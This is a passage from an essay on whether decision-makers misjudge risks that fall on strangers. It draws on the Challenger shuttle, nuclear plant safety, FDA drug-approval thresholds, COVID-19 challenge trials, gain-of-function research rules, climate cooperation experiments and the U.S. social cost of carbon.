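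Targets like these stop decision-makers from choosing a standard after they know the estimated risk, which is why Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable risks before planning an experiment. But a target works only if the risk estimate is accurate. Judged by management's figures, a shuttle with a real risk of 1 in 100 would have met a target of 1 in 100,000.

### Choosing disasters with hindsight

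Investigators searched the files at NASA and TEPCO because something had gone wrong. The files of projects that never failed may contain just as many warnings, and a manager who stopped work for every warning would finish very little. Stories of ignored warnings therefore can't show how often decision-makers misjudge risks.

Feynman partly avoided this problem by also examining parts of the shuttle that had worked. The main engines performed perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet he found the same slow weakening of standards. NASA had originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA let them run for as long as a blade had run when a crack was found. Some people then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

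NASA did not fool itself about the shuttle's flight software as it had about the engines, though it worked under the same budget and schedule. A separate group, acting as a hostile customer, tested each program and treated any error as very serious. It found only about six unexpected errors in all the programming and later changes. Management had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary, but Feynman urged NASA to resist the suggestion.

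Commercial aviation is a much larger counterexample. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. An industry that routinely underestimated risks to strangers could hardly have achieved that. But airlines have advantages that NASA and TEPCO lacked. They make millions of flights a year, so minor failures reveal mistakes before they kill many people. Pilots share the danger, and passengers and insurers notice crashes. Aviation can still fail when there is less evidence to learn from. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had rated a fault in their new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the software didn't have to meet the strictest safety target.

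The Onagawa nuclear plant was 80 kilometers from the center of the 2011 earthquake, closer than Fukushima Daiichi at 150. It stood on ground 14.8 meters high, the tsunami there reached 13 meters, and all three reactors shut down safely. This shows that a company on the same coast could prepare for such a wave. But the example is chosen with hindsight, since a slightly higher wave would have made Onagawa's operator look careless too.

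### Telling a bad estimate from indifference

A fairer test would collect risk estimates from many projects before anyone knew how they turned out, then compare them with the results. Honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, unless the estimation method is biased. If decision-makers mostly underestimate the risk when they would profit from going ahead, while outsiders with the same data do not, self-interest is probably biasing their estimates.

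Deciders then no longer divide neatly into the mistaken and the informed. In the dot experiment, people became more optimistic when a stranger would bear part of the loss. Making deciders pay for more of the harm might therefore improve their estimates as well as their incentives. Better information might not help if they have a reason not to believe it.

Private records can show whether decision-makers believed their own figures. Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant, which shut down after the Fukushima disaster, stands where scientists expect a very large earthquake. To restart two reactors, its operator, Chubu Electric, had to show the regulator how strongly the ground might shake. It said it had generated 20 simulated earthquake waves and chosen the one closest to the average. Employees had actually picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that would make it look average, according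 to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that employees had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data.

Choosing 19 waves to fit a twentieth has to be deliberate, so these employees knew that they were misleading the regulator. They may still have believed that the reactors would survive an earthquake and that the rules were too strict. Indifference would be much closer to proven if evidence showed that someone at Chubu had calculated what a stronger wave would do to the reactors, expected serious damage and continued with the restart.

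## Whether blame makes officials too cautious: public health

Unlike Chubu Electric, the regulators it misled earn nothing when a reactor restarts, but people will blame them if they approve one that later fails. If fear of blame affects risky decisions, it should make officials who protect the public too cautious. Drug regulation is a good place to check this, because officials face the same kind of decision many times and researchers can estimate how much harm each mistake does.

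The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, can err by approving a drug that harms people or by blocking one that would have helped them. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified, and they have medical records and often lawyers. When people die because the FDA blocked a good drug, they appear to have died of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed.

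In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere were already prescribing it, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. Officials rarely seem to become famous for approving a good drug early.

### A threshold for each disease

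To win approval, a company usually has to show in a trial that its drug beats a placebo or an existing treatment by a margin that a useless drug would reach only 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what percentage would do patients the least harm overall. A higher percentage lets through more useless drugs with side effects but blocks fewer good ones.

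They used American data on death and disability from 2010 to score the harm each error does to a patient, from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Taking a useless drug with side effects scored 0.07 for every disease. The score for missing a good drug was the severity of the disease, from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They also counted harm during the trial, when some volunteers take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one.

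Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a drug has an even chance of working before its trial. Let q be the chance that it works once the results are in, c₁ the cost of a bad approval and c₂ the cost of a bad rejection. In their model, approval does less expected harm than rejection when

q/(1−q) > c₁/c₂

For pancreatic cancer, the ratio is 0.07/0.71, so the FDA should approve any drug with more than about a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, which has a severity of 0.05, a drug needs a 58% chance. The table compares these limits with what the 2.5% rule requires in a trial of the size Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend. The last two columns follow from their costs and trial sizes.

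| Disease | Best false-approval rate | Lowest chance of working that justifies approval | Lowest chance of working that passes the 2.5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 9% | 82% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 13% | 76% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 3.3% | 37% | 47% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 58% | 29% |

The rule is too lax for prostate cancer partly because the recommended trial is large, with 2,414 patients in each group. A drug that works as well as the model assumes should easily pass a trial of that size, so a drug that barely passes probably doesn't work.

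The standard threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined and too lax for the other five: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and prostate cancer. Those five make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the study. A commentary by the free-market group FEE cites the analysis as showing that the FDA is "often dramatically too conservative," which fits the count of diseases much better than the count of patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticize regulators as too strict or too lax without specifying the burden of the disease.

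If officials feared only the blame for a bad approval, we would expect them to be too strict about every disease. The mixed result looks more like the effect of using one cutoff for all diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace that cutoff to quality control in manufacturing.

The thresholds depend on the assumptions. Most cancer drugs fail in trials, so assuming an even chance of success may be generous. If a pancreatic cancer drug started with a one-in-ten chance of working, the best false-approval rate in a trial of the same size would drop from 28% to about 8%, still three times the standard. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a revised analysis under the same title. Its abstract gives best rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

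The model also shows how much hidden victims could matter. Suppose officials take into account all the harm from a bad approval but hear about only one in twenty of the patients harmed by a bad rejection. Before approving a treatment for pancreatic cancer, they would then require a 66% chance that it works, rather than 9%, even if they cared equally about every victim they heard of.

In 2010 the FDA published guidance for medical device trials on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency held back from offering similar guidance for drugs until recently. Even in the new guidance, the first approach is to design the trial to meet the usual limit on false approvals, according to *FDA Guidance on Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2026).

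### Which audience is watching

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials work hard to protect the agency's reputation, because its power over drug companies depends on it. This usually favors delay, because officials can end a delay whenever they like but can't easily withdraw an approval without admitting a mistake.

Carpenter's account doesn't always predict caution, though, because an agency has several audiences and some of them punish delay. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), he found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease got more media coverage or its patient groups were richer. In October 1988, AIDS activists drew attention to the people harmed by delay by besieging the FDA's headquarters. That same month, the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases.

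Deadlines seem to have a similar effect. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to target dates for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, officials who expect blame for being late become less careful, which is hard to explain if protecting the public simply makes people timid.

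Pressure from patients may have sped up reviews more than it lowered the standard of proof. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA doesn't mention a looser statistical threshold, even for deadly diseases, in its published descriptions of its faster programs.

### Deaths from a vaccine and deaths from a disease

Officials might also be cautious because they share the public's omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting. This bias may have influenced the physicians' choices.

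In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Someone who wanted as few deaths as possible would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, which averaged about 5 among those who were reluctant. A health department that followed this limit would reject a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and 400 more children in every million would die as a result.

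People showed the same reluctance when they imagined setting policy for many children instead of deciding for their own child. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but not, or not as much, for deaths from the flu.

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that flaws in the earlier questions had produced the result, and they found no general omission bias with different ones. Baron and Ritov found the bias again in new experiments the next year, although some participants preferred to act. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues pooled 21 samples from studies of omission bias and found an average effect of 0.45, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged or blamed someone else than when they made a decision themselves.

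That last result suggests that officials could be cautious without the bias, because they answer to people who blame them more for acting than for failing to act. But people don't always blame action more. Doing nothing may have been harder to defend for the imaginary medical directors in Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' vaccine survey.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Vaccine researchers normally have to wait until enough people in a trial catch the disease. In a *human challenge trial*, they save time by deliberately infecting volunteers. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed doing this for COVID-19 with healthy young adults, who were unlikely to become very ill. Tens of thousands of people later volunteered through a group called 1Day Sooner.

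Supporters of COVID-19 human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, compared the risk to that of donating a kidney, which kills about 3 in 10,000 donors. At that rate, a trial with 200 volunteers would cause 0.06 expected deaths. By December 2020, COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day.

Jeffrey Kahn and colleagues argued that year that such trials were unethical for the time being. Doctors still knew little about the disease and had no reliable cure. Results from young volunteers might not apply to older people, and a death could damage public trust in vaccines. This last objection is partly about blame, but a loss of trust could also lead to more deaths if fewer people chose to be vaccinated.

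British regulators approved the first COVID-19 challenge study in February 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Researchers exposed 36 people aged 18 to 29 to the virus. About half became infected and none became seriously ill. Pfizer's main trial had started in late July 2020 and produced its first results in early November. The results came quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus anyway.

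Caution may therefore have caused much less delay than supporters feared. Researchers also needed months to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and a safe place to use it, so permission alone would not have produced a quick trial. Starting that work earlier might have saved time, but nobody can say how much.

The volunteers had agreed to the risk, so there was a good case for letting them take it if the delay is judged by what risk-bearers would accept. But a volunteer's death would have been easy to trace to the people who approved the trial, while nobody could have traced a particular COVID-19 death to a refusal to approve it.

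### Making viruses more dangerous

Lipsitch, who wanted to let volunteers infect themselves, is also a leading critic of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These two positions are consistent, because people outside a laboratory have not agreed to the risk of an escaped virus.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals. The virus was often fatal to people but had not spread reliably between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. The U.S. government had paid for the work, but its advisers recommended against publishing the papers, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Scientists then paused this kind of research, and journals published both studies in 2012.

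The government's advisers got involved only after the experiments were finished. In 2013, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar work with another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester pointed out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014) that no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

The researchers hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and to help with vaccine design, so the public stood to gain. They also faced some of the danger, since a laboratory worker would probably be the first person infected. But if the virus escaped, almost all of the victims would be people who had no say. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics written after the Second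 World War, to these experiments. Under the code, researchers may endanger human life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. They thought safer methods could provide the benefits of this research.

Published estimates of the danger are very far apart. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity researcher, used records of infections in high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year a laboratory did this work. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Fouchier began with the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, which is less than one three-millionth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest risk.

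Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory each year at the higher probability, and 200 to 140,000 at the lower one.

In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) expected a lower risk than average because his staff handled animals in pairs, worked with closed cabinets and were vaccinated against the virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered that a record with no infections doesn't prove there is no risk. As a rule of thumb, the true yearly rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed, so a thousand laboratory-years without an infection would still allow a rate of 0.3% a year. They added that laboratories around the world usually fail to report infections.

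Ord and colleagues' formula makes the 33-billion-year figure even harder to believe. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the yearly risk is 0.01%, the lowest that Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in ten million a year, more than 3,000 times the yearly risk he estimated.

A scientist judged his own project far safer than outside critics did, though both started from the same data. Motivated belief predicts this difference, but he also knew his laboratory better than they did. The critics wanted to stop the research, so they may have been biased too.

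Accident records support neither extreme very well. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, including 11 infections among workers, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Nobody died, and none of the workers infected anyone else. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* describes SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

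The same paper counts 14 laboratories that were making bird flu contagious among mammals in 2017. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's range applied to each of them, the chance that at least one would cause a pandemic within ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%. Researchers at each laboratory could therefore be right that its risk in a given year was small, even if the combined risk over a decade was serious.

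The government later paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in an American laboratory at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four to include other countries. The total is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or between about one pandemic every 6,000 years and one every 125. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, by Gryphon's Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

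### From funding the research to banning it

The U.S. government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with a review process in 2017. Concern grew after COVID-19, which some people blame on a laboratory and others think came from animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The White House then missed its deadline for new rules (Reason, 2025).

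It issued them on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that could come close to meeting these criteria. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that receive no federal money, or most research done only on computers.

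Scientists disagree about which error the new policy will produce. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research" that could prevent disease.

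There are already signs of too much caution. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that paused work would stay paused until the agency had set its own detailed requirements. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance.

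The penalties also encourage caution. Scientists who fail to recognize and report a dangerous result can lose their federal funding for up to five years, and their universities can be punished too. Scientists who report a harmless project as possibly dangerous face paperwork and a review that should take about 90 days. Many will probably report too much or avoid studying the subject.

The NIH helped pay for the bird flu experiments and now enforces the ban, so a fixed attitude toward strangers among health officials can't explain the change. Officials may be responding to whatever they expect to be blamed for. But the presidency also changed hands, and new evidence about laboratory accidents could also have changed reasonable people's minds.

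### Ordinary people during COVID-19

Ordinary people were also asked to make sacrifices to protect strangers during the pandemic. *Prosociality Predicts Health Behaviors during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), by Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues, used a paid task to measure how willing people were to put others at risk for their own benefit. A large majority were very reluctant, and the most reluctant were also more likely to keep their distance, stay home when sick and buy masks. This is better evidence of a conscience than most laboratory studies provide, because it connects choices in a task with behavior outside it, although that behavior was self-reported.

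Stefan Pichler and colleagues estimated in 2020 that emergency paid sick leave prevented about 400 reported COVID-19 cases a day in each American state where workers gained access to it. Some people had apparently been going to work sick because they couldn't afford to lose the pay.

In *Gambling on others' health*, Loued-Khenissi and Corradi-Dell'Acqua (2024) separated the effect of cost from people's attitude to risk. In May 2020 they asked 344 people about imaginary diseases that threatened them, a loved one or a stranger. Participants could do nothing, pay for a treatment certain to make the illness milder, or pay for an experimental one that might prevent it. The experimental treatment always cost a tenth of their monthly income, while the certain one cost between a tenth and all of it.

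| Person at risk | Chose to pay for either treatment | Took the gamble, among those who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 88% | 56% |
| Loved one | 94% | 48% |
| Stranger | 48% | 72% |

People seemed much more willing to gamble with a stranger's health, but they may only have been saving money, because the gamble was never the more expensive treatment. The researchers therefore asked another 170 people to choose between the treatments without prices, and these people gambled about equally often for everyone. They still offered less money to treat the stranger, although they offered nothing in only about a quarter of cases.

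These surveys separated choosing for someone else from shifting risk onto them. People treated a stranger's risk like their own when the choice cost nothing, but left the stranger with more risk when they could save money. The diseases and payments were hypothetical, and participants in the second survey were unpaid volunteers with higher incomes. Neither survey included a question about whether people would expose a stranger to infection.

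### How to test the pattern

The cases suggest that officials who expect blame for acting are too cautious, and that people who are rewarded for discovery take too much risk. The cases don't prove this, because drug reviewers and virologists also differ in training, legal duties and the size of the disasters they could cause.

An experiment could avoid those differences. Researchers could give experienced reviewers the same proposals and randomly assign them to groups told that the public will learn about deaths from approvals, deaths from refusals, or both. If blame causes the caution, reviewers who expect the public to learn about both should approve more proposals than those who expect it to learn only about deaths from approvals. A separate group could share the credit for any discovery. If rewards cause the boldness, that group should approve riskier projects than the others and give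 lower estimates of the danger when the evidence is unclear.

Funders could run a simpler test on real proposals by asking scientists to estimate the risk of their own project and of a colleague's similar one before anyone decides which to fund. If scientists consistently rate their own work as safer than their colleagues rate it, ambition is probably influencing their estimates, unless independent inspections show that they take better precautions.

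## Whether distance weakens caution: climate policy

An escaped virus would mostly harm people alive today, and the survivors could demand an explanation from whoever let it out. Greenhouse gases do much of their damage in other countries and later decades, to people who can't complain now or repay anyone for being careful. If caution comes from sympathy or fear of blame, it should weaken with distance. Slow progress on cutting emissions may not show this, because people also fail to prevent disasters that would hurt themselves.

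### Games with the players' own money

Manfred Milinski and colleagues showed such failures in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats part of the experiment, six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to raise €120 for a common fund. In each round a player could pay in €0, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they hadn't paid in, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version.

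Each player's equal share of the target was €20. The table compares what a player would keep after paying that share in a group that met the target with what a player would keep on average if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

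When the risk of loss was 10%, not paying was the better bet for the whole group, so missing the target wasn't reckless. When the risk was 90%, every player stood to gain from reaching the target, yet half of the groups missed it. Players wanted others to pay more, and money paid into a fund that fell short gave them no protection.

Real negotiators also don't know exactly how much warming would trigger a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of this uncertainty with a game played by 400 students in groups of ten, who weren't told it was about climate. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. Unless the group bought enough chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15.

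When students knew that their group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. Knowing the size of the loss as well made no clear difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four.

The reason is how much a chip returns to its buyer. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last one saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the usual 5 cents, the buyer gets 20 cents for spending €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. In the earlier arithmetic, a student who refuses to buy keeps the whole saving (g = 1) and bears a tenth of the extra risk (s = 0.1).

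By the same reasoning, cooperation should return once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, because each chip then removes enough risk to be worth contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation changed sharply close to that point. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, no group escaped.

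Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges unreliable. Before buying chips, students made nonbinding pledges about how many they would contribute. In the 2012 experiment, 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged, while more than three-quarters of those who didn't know it bought fewer.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a longer game with 240 members of an Australian university. When groups of six knew they needed $120, 90% of groups raised it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% raised $120. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed that range to between $108 and $132, 70% did, though with ten groups in each version this improvement could be due to chance.

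The uncertain groups were less careless than the gap between 90% and 30% suggests. With such a wide range, the best total for the group was about $107, because each dollar beyond that reduced expected losses by less than a dollar. These groups raised $101 on average, while purely selfish players would have raised about $11.

Players in these games risk their own money and that of the few people in their group, not strangers' money, so their failures can't show that they are indifferent to people far away. The games do show that a group can end up in a disaster every member wanted to avoid, so slow progress on emissions is weak evidence about how much people care.

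### When the rich have less to lose

Climate change is likely to hurt poor countries most, and rich ones can better afford to protect themselves. In games that simulate climate risk, players who are rich and relatively safe are somewhat closer to gambling with other people's losses.

Experiments on unequal groups have produced conflicting results. In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier experiment in which 87% of groups reached the target when players were equally wealthy and 62% when they weren't. The success rate was considerably lower still when the rich players also faced a lower chance of disaster than the poor ones. But in other experiments they review, unequal wealth did not reduce success.

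In Waichman and colleagues' game, six players again needed €120 to avoid a catastrophe that otherwise had a two-in-three chance of happening. Everyone started with €40. Groups succeeded more often when a catastrophe would take 60% of the remaining money from half the players and 90% from the other half than when everyone faced the same loss. In another version, three players started with €48 and faced the smaller loss rate, while the other three started with €32 and faced the larger one. These groups did about as well as groups of equal players.

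The result is less surprising when losses are measured in euros. If nobody paid, a rich player in that last version could expect to lose €19.20 (two-thirds of 60% of €48), the same as a poor player (two-thirds of 90% of €32), even though the rich were safer in percentage terms. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect cooperation from a country that is both rich and almost safe.

### Leaving something for the next group

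*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes an experiment by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues in which six players with €40 each could earn an extra €45 apiece if they pooled €120 for climate projects. Some groups would receive the extra money the next day and others after seven weeks. In a third version, the researchers would instead spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit other people decades later.

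None of the 11 groups in the oak version reached the target. Delaying the reward by seven weeks had a weaker effect. But the oak version changed several things at once: the reward came later, went to strangers, was spread across many of them, and consisted of trees instead of cash. A player might have cared about future people and doubted that a few oaks would help them. Players had no selfish reason to pay for the trees, yet one group raised €116, or more than €19 a person.

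The *intergenerational goods game* is a cleaner test, because one group's greed costs the next group money. In *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014), five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take between 0 and 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group. If they take more, it doesn't refill, and every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Later players can't reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player takes 20.

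Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools in which everyone decided alone. Eighteen went on to a second group, and 14 of those (78%) were already empty. None lasted to the fourth group. Yet 68% of the players had taken 10 units or fewer, giving up at least half of what they could have taken for the sake of people they would never meet.

A single greedy player was often enough to empty the pool, even when most players were generous. If four players take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60. If each player has a 68% chance of taking exactly 10 and otherwise takes 20, the chance that all five take 10 is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

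In another 20 pools, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median vote, the middle one of the five. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Under this rule, only three of the five players had to hold back. If each player still had a 68% chance of holding back, the rule alone would raise a pool's chance of surviving one round from 15% to 81%. But the players also became more generous, and 88% voted for 10 units or fewer, which raises the chance to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues think some people had taken more when deciding alone because they feared that others would empty the pool anyway.

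The vote failed to protect the pool when it bound only three of the five players. Those three had to take the median of their votes, while the other two took what they liked without learning the result. If the other two each took 20 units, the voters could save the pool only by taking about three units each. Players who wanted to protect the pool again had reason to think their restraint would be wasted. Hauser and colleagues used players' actual decisions to simulate thousands of pools over 15 generations. About 84% survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players.

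A binding vote also protected the pool when players weren't sure how much they could safely take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) recruited 415 people online and set the limit at 40 units, but told some only that it lay between 30 and 50. Groups of those players left the pool intact 23.1% of the time without a vote and 84.6% of the time with one. Uncertainty made no clear difference with or without a vote, perhaps because players who decided alone destroyed most of the pools even when they knew the limit.

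The votes worked because most players were willing to leave something for future players, who had no vote. A majority that wanted everything could have taken it. Generosity also cost little, since a player in Balmford and colleagues' game could earn at most a dollar from the pool.

These games show that many people give real weight to strangers who come later, but not how that compares with the weight they give themselves. In *Having a stake in the future*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring this by giving some players a 50% chance of inheriting the pool. Those players left more for the next round than players without that chance, so self-interest added to their caution. The effect disappeared when the researchers played sounds of people chatting. The researchers think the sounds made players imagine a larger crowd and a smaller chance of benefiting.

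### A price on harm to strangers

The American government has at times put a dollar figure on the harm that emissions do to other people. This figure, the *social cost of carbon*, is an estimate of all the future damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A rule that cuts emissions for $30 a ton is worth adopting if the figure is $50, but looks like a waste of money if it is $7.

Two accounting choices can shrink the figure without any change in the science. Officials can count only the damage inside the United States, and they can raise the *discount rate*, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a future loss for each year of waiting. Damage of D dollars in t years, discounted at a rate r, has a present value of

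D/(1+r)^t

Suppose a ton emitted today will cause $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Discounted at 3% a year, that damage is worth about $52 now. If 14% of it falls on Americans and officials ignore the rest, the figure drops to about $7. If they also raise the discount rate to 7%, it drops to 16 cents.

Official values have followed the same pattern, though less steeply, because much of the damage comes within a century. The Obama administration's first government-wide figure, in 2010, was $21 a ton. The table shows later values for a ton emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 dollars.

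| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Worldwide | 3% | About $50 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 3% | About $7 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 7% | About $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |

The first Trump administration used discount rates of both 3% and 7%. Leaving out harm to foreigners removed about six-sevenths of the value, and moving from 3% to 7% removed about six-sevenths of what was left. The domestic figures were also rough, because the models largely ignored how damage abroad can hurt Americans, such as through lost trade or war.

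The government's estimate of the social cost of carbon rose under Biden partly because of newer science. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the estimate was $76 a ton in 2021 and $120 in 2023, so better models raised it by more than half. Lowering the discount rate to 2% then raised the 2023 estimate to $190.

In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the Biden-era figures and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage unless a law plainly required it. For most decisions, this has the same effect as setting the value at zero.

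In 2026 the administration began removing the rules that such figures had helped to justify. In September the EPA revoked limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, arguing that these emissions don't contribute to dangerous air pollution (Gross 2026, *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*). *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (CBS News) reported that opponents were expected to sue at once, and that the change could stop future administrations from restoring the limits. In October the administration announced that it would also rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*).

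The official value fell from about $50 to between $1 and $7 after one election and returned to $51 after the next. Americans' feelings about foreigners can't have changed that much in four years, so the figure measures how much weight each administration chose to give strangers in its accounts.

### What a discount rate says about the unborn

A high discount rate doesn't have to mean that officials care less about people born later. Economists often split the rate into parts:

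r = δ + η × growth

Here δ (delta) is the part of the rate that discounts future welfare only because it comes later. The other part allows for future people being richer, so a lost dollar hurts them less. Growth is the yearly rise in income per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With 2% growth and η equal to 1, the rate is 2% even if δ is zero, so that everyone's welfare counts equally.

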